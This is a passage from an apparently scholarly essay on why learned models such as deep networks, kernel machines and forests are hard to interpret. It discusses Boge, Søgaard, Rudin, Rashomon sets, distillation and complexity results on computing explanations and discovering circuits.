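Søgaard objects that other learned models raise the same problem, and he mentions kernel machines and ensembles. A *kernel machine* classifies a new case by comparing it with training examples:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), αᵢ is a weight that training sets, b is a constant, and the kernel k measures similarity. The sign of f(x) gives the class. One simple kernel multiplies two points coordinate by coordinate, adds the products and squares the total. For points (u, v) and (s, t), this gives:

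(us + vt)² = u²s² + 2uvst + v²t²

The machine therefore works with the squares of the coordinates, although nobody lists them as inputs. The squared distance from the centre is u² + v², so it can learn a circular boundary without anyone specifying a circle. A reader can write out all the hidden combinations for this kernel, but not for the commonly used Gaussian kernel, which has infinitely many.

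Boosted trees are an ensemble, and their results on the supersymmetry task support Søgaard's objection. It may still be easier to find out what such models use. *Machine Learning Optimized Search for the Z′ from U(1)Lμ−Lτ at the LHC* (2021) describes boosted trees that produced a ranking of their 54 input variables by usefulness. Physicists could use this ranking to build much simpler classifiers that had far fewer inputs and performed nearly as well. But the ranking covers only variables that someone supplied. If the trees effectively combine several raw measurements into something like a mass, the ranking lists the measurements but not the combination.

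What-opacity arises when training can build useful combinations of the inputs that nobody listed beforehand. It is not specific to deep networks, and some learned models don't have it. For example, anyone can read off which words a naive Bayes spam filter uses and how much each one counts. People can also learn to rely on something without knowing it, as Søgaard's doctor may with bushy eyebrows.

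### Continuity with earlier science

Before Boge wrote about what-opacity, he and Grünke had distinguished how a machine learns from what it learns. They concluded then that every kind of opacity they had found was continuous with ordinary science. They compared model-opacity, the lack of a theory that explains a network's success, with the philosopher Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists cannot be sure that they have thought of every serious rival to a theory, however successful it is. Data planing can narrow the range of possible theories, but it will not supply one that nobody has conceived. Boge and Grünke did allow that physicists can ask a colleague what intuitions led to a discovery but cannot ask a machine.

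Boge's later claim does not flatly contradict this, because what-opacity is narrower than model-opacity. Balmer could not explain his pattern of spectral lines, but he could write it down. In its later form, his formula reads:

1/λ = R(1/4 − 1/n²)

Balmer's formula for the visible spectral lines of hydrogen can be written as 1/λ = R(1/4 − 1/n²), where λ is the wavelength of a line, R is a constant, and n is a whole number greater than 2. Balmer had the formula but no explanation for it, so he faced model-opacity without what-opacity. Physicists whose network finds a new signal may lack both the explanation and the formula.

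Andrews denies more generally that machine learning breaks with earlier scientific modelling. Boge's own description of particle physics gives this view some support. Before a network receives any data, physicists have used hypotheses to decide which collisions to record, interpreted electrical signals as particle tracks, and labelled events as signal or background. The data therefore already depend on theory. But the physicists' choices do not determine which combinations of inputs the network will use, and this is the only difference from earlier modelling that Boge's argument requires.

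### What scientists can understand from a prediction

Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a model without knowing how the model works. For example, nobody needs to know whether Schelling's model ran on a computer or a checkerboard to understand how mild preferences can produce segregation. She thinks understanding is limited instead by *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. An opaque network can help scientists understand the world if there is good evidence for this link, and even a transparent one may not help without it.

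Boge considers his account compatible with Sullivan's, since he also thinks scientists need background knowledge to connect a network to the world. But what-opacity can make the evidence she asks for harder to get. Physicists often train classifiers on simulated collisions, and a network may learn a quirk of the simulation that real collisions lack. If the physicists knew which pattern the network used, they could check whether it occurs in real data. Otherwise they have to test the network on known particles and hope it is equally reliable for unknown ones.

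Duede argues that opacity matters little when scientists can justify a finding independently. For example, astronomers used a network called SPINN to find four new pulsars and confirmed them with further observations. The pulsars exist regardless of how the network picked them out. Another network learned from the text of scientific papers to suggest materials that convert heat into electricity, and laboratories can measure whether its suggestions work. In tests on older papers, between 20 and 45 per cent of its top 50 suggestions were materials that researchers reported up to 18 years later.

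This covers many scientific uses, but not those in which nobody can check the result. If a network selects which collisions the Large Hadron Collider records, physicists cannot go back to those it discards. They can keep a random sample of rejected events, but the sample may well miss a rare particle. A confirmed discovery may also still lack an explanation. Astronomers already had a theory of pulsars when SPINN found new ones. If a network flags something unfamiliar, they learn only that it exists.

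In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart asks when a network's prediction lets scientists understand why something happens. He combines several philosophical accounts of understanding into a set of conditions. There must be an explanation that is at least roughly correct and free of irrelevant information. The scientists must accept it, be justified in accepting it, and be able to draw conclusions from it.

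One of Beisbart's examples is a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their builders used hardly any knowledge of meteorology. If one of them correctly predicts a cold night, its parameters might contain an explanation, such as how clear skies let heat escape, or only reliable correlations. Beisbart argues that scientists typically do not know whether a network contains an explanation, so they cannot accept or reason with one that it does contain. He agrees with Sullivan and others that scientists can learn explanatory facts by investigating a network thoroughly. His negative conclusion is about ordinary networks whose users just read off the predictions, and it is convincing for those networks.

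### Concepts that people do not have

In the studies by Baldi, Chang and Senior, researchers recognised much of what a network used because they already had names for it. A network might also use something for which people have no concept. In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt collect evidence that networks can acquire concepts nobody taught them. They speak of networks as having concepts for the sake of argument, though Boge thinks networks only emulate having them.

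In a study by Iten and colleagues, a network had to pass all its information through a layer with only a few units. Once the network had learned to predict the positions of a simulated pendulum, those units represented the two constants in the pendulum's equation of motion, which the network had never received. Another network learned to predict where the Sun and planets appear from Earth, and its narrow layer represented angles as measured from the Sun. Both results depend on an architecture that forces the network to compress information, and in both cases physicists already knew the right answer and could compare the units with it.

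Image classifiers provide evidence of patterns that people don't use. In a well-known case, researchers added faint noise to a picture of a panda, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with more confidence than it had given to "panda" before. The two pictures look the same to people. A 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that such mistakes can arise because networks rely on real patterns in the images. They built a training set in which the only useful patterns were ones that slight disturbances can destroy. A network trained on it still classified ordinary test images well, so these fragile patterns, which people had not noticed, also occur in ordinary images and help to predict the correct label.

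The consequences could be more serious in a science that has no theory to explain what a network finds. Boge thinks the gap between discovery and understanding would be widest if a network trained without labels, in an exploratory experiment, found something unexpected that physicists could explain only with radically new concepts. When the muon was unexpectedly discovered, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked, "Who ordered that?" Physicists might ask the same about a pattern they cannot even describe. Farina and colleagues have already tested unlabelled training for this purpose on simulated collisions. They trained a network to compress and rebuild the collisions, and it could pick out anomalous events even when its training data included some, provided there were not too many.

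Boge and de Regt are more cautious about how soon this could happen. They think networks are unlikely to discover new phenomena reliably without substantial help from theory, and they expect physicists to combine the two. If physicists know from theory what kinds of pattern to look for, they have a better chance of recognising what the network has found.

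## Size, and whether the network or the task is to blame

Søgaard offers a simpler explanation, that deep networks are hard to understand because they are too big. He reaches it by testing five properties that other writers have blamed: size (the number of parameters), continuity (the use of smoothly varying values instead of symbols), nonlinearity, *instrumentality* (a lack of assigned meanings, as in Boge's c-instrumental models) and incrementality.

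### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard tests each property the same way he tested the lack of assigned meanings. He adds it to a small decision tree or naive Bayes classifier and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing properties from a deep network would be a worse test, because a network with two sources of opacity would stay opaque after losing one of them.

His decision tree sorts coloured shapes. If a shape is red, the tree outputs 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. If it is blue, the outputs are reversed. This is exclusive-or again, with "red" and "box" as the two switches. No linear model can compute it, yet anyone can follow the tree, so nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque.

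His naive Bayes classifier uses only shape. Suppose the two classes are equally common, 90 per cent of class 1 are boxes, and class 0 is half boxes and half cylinders. The probability that a cylinder belongs to class 1 is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. For a box it is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. The classifier is easy to understand even though it works with continuous values, so continuity is not sufficient for opacity either. Rounding a network's parameters to two possible values, as some researchers do, will therefore not by itself make the network transparent.

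Søgaard also adds a nonlinear step to such a classifier. The new model reports "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. It is confident about cylinders and not about boxes, which is no harder to follow. He then chains two steps that resemble those in a deep network:

f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, otherwise x

g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, otherwise x

A reader can work out that g(x) is x for x up to 15, 4x + 3 for x above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for x above 30. A chain of many steps would be hard to follow, but Søgaard attributes that difficulty to the chain's length.

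Søgaard argues that a naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters can be opaque, even though a reader could go through them one at a time, and uses film reviews as an example. If a short review contains four positive words and two negative ones, a person can explain the classifier's verdict by saying that the four outweigh the two. A review with thousands of such words has too many to hold in mind, and not every problem can be solved using only a few. A decision tree with a million nested conditions would be just as hard to understand.

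| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the algorithm guarantees the same model for every order of the data |

Søgaard concludes that nothing about the opacity of deep networks is unique to them. He also hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque.

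### Properties in combination

Deep networks usually have several of these properties at once, and the combination might make them opaque even if no single property does. Søgaard replies that many networks lack one of the five, such as those with no nonlinear step. He adds that *online random forests*, which combine many decision trees and update them as examples arrive, are also large, instrumental and incremental, although people usually regard them as transparent.

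The forests are a weak example of transparency. Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman, who invented random forests, wrote that doctors could not interpret "a black box containing fifty trees hooked together". If large forests really are transparent, size alone cannot make a model opaque.

Søgaard's other reply is that he has found no small opaque models in the literature. But some combinations may matter only when a model has many steps. Consider a layer that computes the following for x between 0 and 1:

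T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)

A layer with two hidden units can produce an output that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input increases. Twenty such layers stacked together have 40 hidden units and 121 parameters, but the graph of the final output has over a million straight segments. Changing the input by about a millionth can move the output from 0 to 1. Without the nonlinear step in each layer, the graph would be a single straight line, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

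People can describe this network because every layer makes the same fold, but they might have no such shortcut if the layers differed irregularly. Depth and nonlinearity therefore together have an effect that neither has alone, and a test on models with one or two steps cannot detect it. The example also suggests that the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a person has to follow. Wolfram's rule for a pattern that lasts 40 steps had only 27 entries, and he could find no mechanism in it. Søgaard could count the steps of a computation as part of its size, but his conclusion would then be about long computations, not models with many parameters.

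### Parameters that people can read singly

A spam filter with a million parameters and a deep network of the same size are both too large to hold in mind. They differ in what a reader can learn from one part. A naive Bayes filter multiplies the initial odds of spam by one factor for each word:

factor for a word = P(word | spam) / P(word | not spam)

If "free" occurs in 20 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of other messages, its presence multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 20, whatever other words the message contains. Readers can rank the words by these factors. They can also divide the work, with one person checking the medical words and another the financial ones, and then combine their results.

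In the exclusive-or networks, the first switch's contribution can't be described without mentioning the second. Turning on the first switch changes the output from 0 to 1 if the second is off, and from 1 to 0 if it is on. With 20 switches, a model that adds up separate contributions has only 20 contributions to learn about, whereas a model with unrestricted interactions could respond differently to each of 1,048,576 combinations.

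Both large models are inference-opaque by Søgaard's definition, but people can overcome much more of the filter's opacity than the other model's by dividing the work among themselves, as the ATLAS physicists did with their simulation.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) calls a model *fathomable* if a person can contemplate the whole of it at once and step through its calculations in a reasonable time, and *intelligible* if people can inspect it, even if not all at once. Any computer model is at least *tractable*, because its operations are precisely defined. Zerilli counts simple linear regression as fathomable, and long rule lists, boosted trees and random forests as intelligible but not fathomable. Image-recognition networks, support vector machines (a type of kernel machine) and humans are only tractable.

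Zerilli argues that the opacity of networks is "categorically different" from that of large linear models. Human memory and attention limit how much of a large linear model people can grasp. In a network, many inputs interact, and their effects are practically impossible to disentangle. He compares this to processes that the psychologist David Marr described in 1977 as ones "whose interaction is its own simplest description".

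Zerilli mistakenly uses linearity as the criterion for intelligibility. Søgaard points out that the "confident" classifier would fail this criterion despite being easy to understand. Random forests are nonlinear too, so Zerilli's own classification does not follow it. Independence between the parts would be a better criterion. A *generalised additive model*, for example, gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results, so people can inspect one curve at a time even though the model is nonlinear. In a model of reoffending, the curve for age can fall and then level off, as Rudin suggests it should.

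Søgaard also objects that a network can generally be translated into a decision tree that computes the same function, so if networks are always unintelligible, trees must be too. But the tree can be much larger than the network. The folding network has 121 parameters, while an equivalent tree would need a separate branch for each of the network's million segments, though each condition would be easy to read.

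Søgaard's broader conclusion holds despite these objections. Interaction makes a model harder to understand than size alone would, but it occurs not only in deep networks but also in kernel machines, boosted trees and programs that people write.

### Simple models that perform as well

If interaction and size make a model opaque, a simpler model might avoid the problem, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that people can often use one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful variables, such as a table of people's ages and criminal records.

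One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A learned model with three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. The extra information also makes errors more likely. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake.

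Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Accuracy improved more when researchers used interpretable models to find and correct problems in the data. Rudin cites a credit scorecard by Bruce Hoadley of the firm Fair Isaac that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data.

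She thinks Breiman believed in the trade-off partly because he compared complex models with poor simple ones. His 1984 method for building decision trees chose splits by rules of thumb and did not optimise the whole tree. Modern programs can find accurate trees with few branches in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

### Sets of equally good models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a mathematical reason to expect good simple models. They define the *Rashomon set*, which they name after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes:

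R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

Here F is the class of models under consideration, L is the loss on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is a small tolerance. The set contains every model in F that does almost as well as f*. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

If a large share of models are nearly as good as the best, even a small selection probably includes one of them. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 models are that good. The chance that 526 models picked at random include none of them is about 0.5 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent are that good, Semenova and colleagues calculate that a comparable guarantee takes 5,156 models.

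Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample. Their more realistic theorem assumes that similar models have similar losses and that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. If the Rashomon set is also large enough, the theorem guarantees that several good simple models exist.

The argument depends heavily on the second condition, which is harder to meet when inputs have many dimensions. Semenova and colleagues list a result about approximating smooth functions by functions that, like a decision tree, give a constant output within each of N regions. With d input dimensions, the guaranteed error falls in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that error takes four times as many regions in two dimensions. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, where each pixel is a dimension, it takes 2^784 times as many, or about 10^236. This is the worst case, and real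 pictures are more regular. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), almost any method does well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of this size. But for images in general, the theorem gives little reason to expect that a small tree will work.

To check for a large Rashomon set without much effort, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several different algorithms on the data. If they perform similarly, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. On the raw measurements in Baldi and colleagues' supersymmetry task, boosted trees, a shallow network and a deep one did about equally well, which gives some reason to expect a good simple model. In the Higgs task the deep network did much better than the others, so there is less reason to expect one.

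### Copying a large network into a small one

Another way to get a smaller model is *distillation*, in which researchers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. Søgaard treats it as a compromise between two goals, which a formula can express as minimising:

D(f, g) + λ × size(g)

D(f, g) measures how much the copy, g, differs from the original network, f, and λ sets how much it matters that the copy is small. Making the copy smaller can make it differ more from the network, just as a shorter summary of a novel has to leave out more.

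Søgaard recommends distillation and similar methods because he thinks size is the problem. But a much smaller network may still be too large to understand. He notes that researchers can sometimes remove 19 of every 20 parameters with only a small drop in performance. A network with a billion parameters would still have 50 million left. Ba and Caruana showed in 2014 that shallow networks could imitate deep ones, but in some cases the shallow copies had as many parameters as the originals.

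A good copy may also mislead people about the original. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race in her data, a copy could imitate the model fairly accurately by using race. Somebody who read the copy would then wrongly conclude that the original uses race too.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* adds that imitating an existing model generally involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, even where predicting the real outcomes does not. Suppose 60 out of every 100 borrowers repay their loans, and nothing in the data helps predict which ones. Because of an accidental pattern in its training data, a complex model predicts repayment for 80 borrowers and default for the other 20. On average, its predictions are correct for 48 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, or 56 in total. A one-line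 model that always predicts repayment is correct for 60. Yet it agrees with the complex model on only 80 borrowers, and a closer copy would have to reproduce the accidental pattern. Training a simple model directly on the data can therefore work better than distilling a complex one.

### How much detail the task requires

Some tasks may require a large model. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), a forum post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, argues that large networks are hard to read mostly because of what they model. The title refers to a common complaint that deep learning produces "giant inscrutable matrices" and that researchers should build AI from something easier to read. 1a3orn replies that people can write about anything that exists or could exist, so a model that predicts text well has to represent an enormous range of things. 1a3orn predicts that any model that predicts text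 as well as current language models do would also be very hard to interpret at first.

1a3orn adds that the known alternatives would be worse. Brains also consist of many simple connected units, but their cells fire at different times, and even measuring the strength of one connection can take a great deal of work. In a digital network, researchers can read every weight and repeat every calculation.

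A counting argument shows that a task can set a minimum size for any model that performs it. A model that takes up b bits of storage can have at most 2^b different forms. If a task depends on k independent yes-or-no facts, there are 2^k possible combinations of answers, so a model that gets them all right needs at least k bits. This limit applies to every architecture and training method, and also to a program in which someone writes the facts down by hand.

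Experiments on scaling provide weaker evidence. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss of a language model falls roughly in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, when data and computing power are not the limit. Making a network ten times larger would reduce its loss by about 16 per cent, and halving it would take a network about 9,000 times larger. But these figures describe one family of networks, and a different kind of model might need fewer parameters.

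*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) suggests why larger networks do better. In its toy networks, when many features shared units, loss was roughly inversely proportional to layer width because wider layers reduced the interference between features. This fits 1a3orn's view that a rich task needs a large model, but it also connects performance to the sharing of units among features, which makes the units hard to read.

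A task can require a very detailed model without requiring one whose parts are hard to understand. For a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a table that counts how often each two-word sequence occurs has 400 million entries, and a person can understand any of them. But the table predicts text poorly because it considers only one previous word. A table based on two previous words would have 8 trillion entries, and most of the sequences would never occur in the training text. A network can handle new sequences because it uses the same parameters for many different ones. This sharing makes the network useful, but it also means that nobody can explain a parameter by pointing to a single sequence.

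1a3orn's claim is therefore more convincing about size than about legibility. 1a3orn compares the critics to an astronomer in 1600 who dismisses Tycho Brahe's tables of observations as inscrutable, shortly before Johannes Kepler used them to discover his laws. But Kepler succeeded because a few short laws describe how planets move. If language is as rich as 1a3orn says, there may be no comparably short laws for a language model.

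### Tables, images and text

Both sides have evidence, but mostly about different types of data. Räz (2024) notes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that deep networks may suit unstructured data with many dimensions, while random forests and boosted trees may suit tables whose variables have an intuitive meaning.

| Data | Example | How simpler models compare |
|---|---|---|
| Table of meaningful variables | New York's electricity grid | Algorithms at most 1% apart |
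| Table of meaningful variables | Credit scoring | Scorecard slightly better than a network with 2,000 weights |
| Table of raw measurements | Simulated Higgs collisions | Shallow network 0.733, deep network 0.880 |
| Simple images | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Almost any method does well |
| Images in general | Recognising objects | Complex networks dominate |
| Text | Language processing | Complex networks dominate |

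Rudin (2025) concedes the last two rows and attributes the pattern to noise. A problem is noisy if the same input can have different outcomes. Predicting loan repayment is noisy because two borrowers with identical records may behave differently. Recognising a chair in a picture is not, because the same picture always shows a chair. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains how noise favours simple models. Complex models fit chance patterns in noisy training data and then do badly on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler models, many of which do about equally well. Rudin classes vision and language as non-noisy, and says that complex networks have not improved results on many noisy problems.

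The Higgs task is an exception. Its data form a table and the problem is noisy, because signal and background events can produce the same measurements, yet the deep network was still much better. Predicting the next word is noisy as well, since many words could follow "She opened the". In both cases researchers had a great deal of data, which makes small patterns easier to detect despite the noise. Suppose an unusual combination of traits raises the chance of some outcome from 50 to 52 per cent. Among 100 people with these traits, the observed rate typically varies by about 5 percentage points by chance, which hides the difference. Among a million, it varies by about 0.05 points, so a complex model can use the difference without fitting chance variation.

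Preparing the data can also move part of the complexity out of the model and into steps that people carried out and can explain. For the New York grid, researchers turned repair notes and old cable records into meaningful variables before they fitted a model. The number of a person's past crimes likewise condenses a long record into one figure. The invariant masses were prepared variables of this kind in the Higgs task, but even with them the shallow network performed well below the deep one. For most images and texts, nobody knows how to write down all the variables that a simple model would need, so the network has to learn them during training.

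Even when a network must learn a complex task, its designers have some choice about how it stores what it learns. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that some vision networks designed to compare new images with known cases, or to represent different concepts separately, were as accurate as unconstrained ones. These networks are still large, but people have a better chance of understanding them part by part.

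## How hard explanations are to compute for different kinds of model

Rankings of models by how easy they are to understand, such as Zerilli's, rest largely on judgement. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose measuring how much computation it takes to answer a given question about a model's output, which does not depend on a human reader. If the question is easier to answer for one kind of model than for another, they call the first kind more interpretable with respect to that question.

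### Two questions about one output

Suppose a model f has inputs and an output that are each 0 or 1, and somebody wants to know why it gives the output f(x) for the input x. A *sufficient reason* is a set S of inputs whose values in x fix the output, whatever the other inputs are:

f(z) = f(x) for every z that agrees with x on S

The smallest sufficient reason is the one with the fewest inputs. The *minimum change required* is the smallest number of inputs that somebody has to flip to get the opposite output:

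the minimum of d(x, y) over all y with f(y) ≠ f(x)

Here d(x, y) counts the inputs on which x and y differ. For a refused loan, a sufficient reason might be that the applicant has no income and an unpaid debt, whatever else the form contains. The minimum change might be to pay off the debt.

The majority of three bits is 1 when at least two of them are 1, so the input (1, 1, 0) gives 1. The first two inputs fix this output, because two ones are a majority whatever the third input is. No single input fixes it, since the other two could both be 0, so the smallest sufficient reason has size 2. Changing either of the first two inputs to 0 changes the output, so the minimum change is one input.

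The *parity* of three bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so (1, 1, 0) gives 0. Flipping any one input changes the output, so the minimum change is again 1. But this also means that even the smallest sufficient reason must contain all three inputs.

Checking every possible set of inputs against every setting of the remaining inputs takes 27 checks for a model with three inputs and about 206 trillion for a model with 30. The practical question is whether an algorithm can avoid most of these checks.

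### Grades of difficulty

Complexity theory describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size in the worst case. A yes-or-no problem is in the class *P* if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. It is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check within such a number of steps. For example, if flipping five inputs would change a model's output, the evidence is a list of those five inputs, which a computer can check by running the model once with them flipped.

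The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

The class *coNP* contains problems where "no" answers have evidence that is quick to check. One example is deciding whether a set of inputs fixes the output, since a single counterexample shows that it doesn't. Finding a *small* set that fixes the output can be harder still, because even a correct guess may be hard to confirm. Problems with this structure belong to the class *Σ₂ᵖ*. The class *#P* contains counting problems, such as how many settings of some inputs lead to the output 1.

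### Linear models, decision diagrams and networks

Barceló and colleagues compare linear models, decision diagrams and neural networks. The linear models add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The decision diagrams are like decision trees whose branches may rejoin, and no path tests the same input twice. The neural networks use max(0, z) as the nonlinear step.

| Question | Linear models | Decision diagrams | Multilayer networks |
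|---|---|---|---|
| Can flipping at most k inputs change the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do some k inputs, or fewer, fix the output? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of inputs fix the output? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many settings of the free inputs give 1? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

The first three questions are easy to answer for linear models because an algorithm can rank the inputs. Suppose a model outputs 1 when 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ is at least 6, and all four inputs are 1. To find the minimum change, the algorithm turns off inputs in order of weight, largest first. Turning off x₁ leaves a total of 6, which is still enough. Turning off x₂ as well leaves 3, so the minimum change is 2 inputs. To find the smallest sufficient reason, the algorithm keeps inputs in the same order, with all the others set to 0, until the total reaches 6. Keeping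 x₁ gives only 5, but keeping x₂ as well gives 8, so the smallest sufficient reason also has 2 inputs.

An algorithm can check a proposed sufficient reason in a decision diagram by deleting the branches that contradict it and seeing whether all the remaining endpoints give the same output. But finding the *smallest* sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree. The path an input follows through a tree always gives a sufficient reason, but it may include unnecessary tests.

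Neither linear models nor decision diagrams are therefore easier on every question, and networks are never easier than either. Counting is equally hard for networks and linear models, but Barceló and colleagues find that an efficient algorithm can approximate the count for a linear model, while under standard assumptions none can for networks in general.

These grades measure the work relative to the size of the model, which makes trees look easier to explain than they are. A decision tree for the parity of 20 bits needs more than a million endpoints, whereas a diagram whose branches rejoin needs only 39 tests. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of such a tree still has a very large input to process.

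### Why networks are hard

The proof for the minimum change uses a graph problem called vertex cover. In a museum whose corridors meet at junctions, the problem is to decide whether k guards, standing at junctions, are enough for every corridor to have a guard at at least one end. This problem is NP-complete.

Give each junction an input that is 1 if a guard stands there, and consider the function that is 1 when every corridor has a guard. For a triangular museum with three junctions it is:

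(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₃)

This function is the majority of three bits. With no guards, the input is (0, 0, 0) and the output is 0. The smallest number of input flips that changes the output to 1 equals the smallest number of guards that can cover the museum, which is two.

The last step is to build a network that computes the function. A single unit can compute "not x" as max(0, 1 − x), and another can compute "x₁ and … and xₙ" as max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)). "Or" can be built from these two, because "a or b" means the same as "not (not a and not b)". Barceló and colleagues connect such units to turn any logic circuit into an equivalent network that is not much larger. An algorithm that quickly found the minimum change for every network would therefore quickly solve the museum problem, and with it every other problem in NP.

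The construction needs only a few layers, so the problem falls into the same standard complexity class for shallow and deep networks. Barceló and colleagues use a finer analysis, which treats the number of permitted changes as a separate, small quantity. They show that, under an unproven assumption and with a limit on the digits in each weight, the minimum change is easier to find for networks with six layers than for those with 36. This partly supports the idea that depth adds to opacity, but the theorem is too coarse to compare six layers with twelve.

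### Forests and other combinations of simple models

A random forest outputs the class that most of its decision trees choose. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) shows that forests can similarly imitate logical formulas. To compute the majority of three bits, one tree can test whether x₁ and x₂ are both 1, a second can test x₁ and x₃, and a third x₂ and x₃. Two more trees always output 1, so at least three of the five trees output 1 whenever any test succeeds. The same method works for any formula that joins a list of such tests with "or". As a result, even checking that a set of inputs is a sufficient reason, and that none of them can be dropped, is harder than any problem in NP under the usual assumptions.

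Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, find that limiting the number of trees in such combinations removes the difficulty for most questions, but making the individual trees very small does not. The algorithms take roughly mᵏ steps for k trees with m endpoints each. If each tree has 100 endpoints, that is a million steps for three trees and 10¹⁰⁰ for 50, the number of trees in Breiman's remark about black boxes. Shapley values, a popular way of dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, are likewise quick to compute for one tree and hard for many. Bassan and colleagues conclude that explanations are easier to compute for a few deep trees than for many shallow ones.

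Explanations that are easy to compute for one linear model can become hard to compute when just two are combined. Suppose one model outputs 1 if a weighted sum is above a target, the other outputs 1 if it is below, and the pair outputs 1 if either model does. The pair then outputs 0 only when some of the weights add up to exactly the target, and deciding whether any selection of them does is NP-complete. This hardness depends on the weights having many digits. If they are small whole numbers, an algorithm can list every total they can reach.

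Combining networks makes no such difference, because several networks and a majority rule are together just a larger network.

### Finding circuits inside a network

The questions so far are about inputs, but researchers also look inside a network for a *circuit*, a part that carries out an identifiable step of the network's computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) precisely defines several versions of this search. In one, a set of units is a *sufficient circuit* if it reproduces the network's output when all other units are set to zero.

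The first exclusive-or network, whose output is h₁ − 2h₂, shows why the range of inputs matters. The unit h₁ alone gives the right output for (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), but for (1, 1) it gives 2 instead of 0. A set of units that is sufficient for every input must therefore include both.

Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of a given size is NP-complete for one known input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all possible inputs. The problem is hard even for shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient approximation in each of the five senses they consider. They think the difference in difficulty between one input and all inputs partly explains why a circuit may pass tests on a dataset and then fail elsewhere, as h₁ would if the tests left out (1, 1).

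Some less demanding searches can be done quickly, such as finding units that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another. An algorithm can also quickly find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the output for a given input and contains at least one unit whose removal changes that output. It can do this by removing units one by one until the output changes, then restoring the last one removed. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary units. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that existing automated methods succeed mainly at finding circuits of this kind.

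### Hardness without training

These theorems support a limited claim about specificity, that how hard a learned model's outputs are to explain depends on the kind of model as well as its size. An algorithm can find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear model's output with little more than sorting, even if the model has a million inputs, but no known algorithm does this efficiently for all neural networks, even those with far fewer inputs.

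The theorems apply to every network of a certain form, whether or not it was trained, and the hard examples in the proofs are networks that somebody could build by hand from a formula. Networks are hard to explain in this sense because they are expressive enough to imitate any logic circuit, so questions about them are at least as hard as the same questions about circuits. They are not much harder, because a computer that runs a network is itself a logic circuit. A chip that engineers designed gate by gate, or a set of lending rules that a bank's staff wrote, can therefore raise the same difficulty. Linear models avoid it because they can express far fewer functions (they cannot compute exclusive-or, for example).

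Explanations of brains may also be hard to compute. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that a version of understanding a cognitive system from its circuits is computationally hard, and hard to approximate, even if researchers overcome many of the practical obstacles. Their proofs use abstract networks, so they establish a limit on a general method but don't show that any actual brain is hard to explain.

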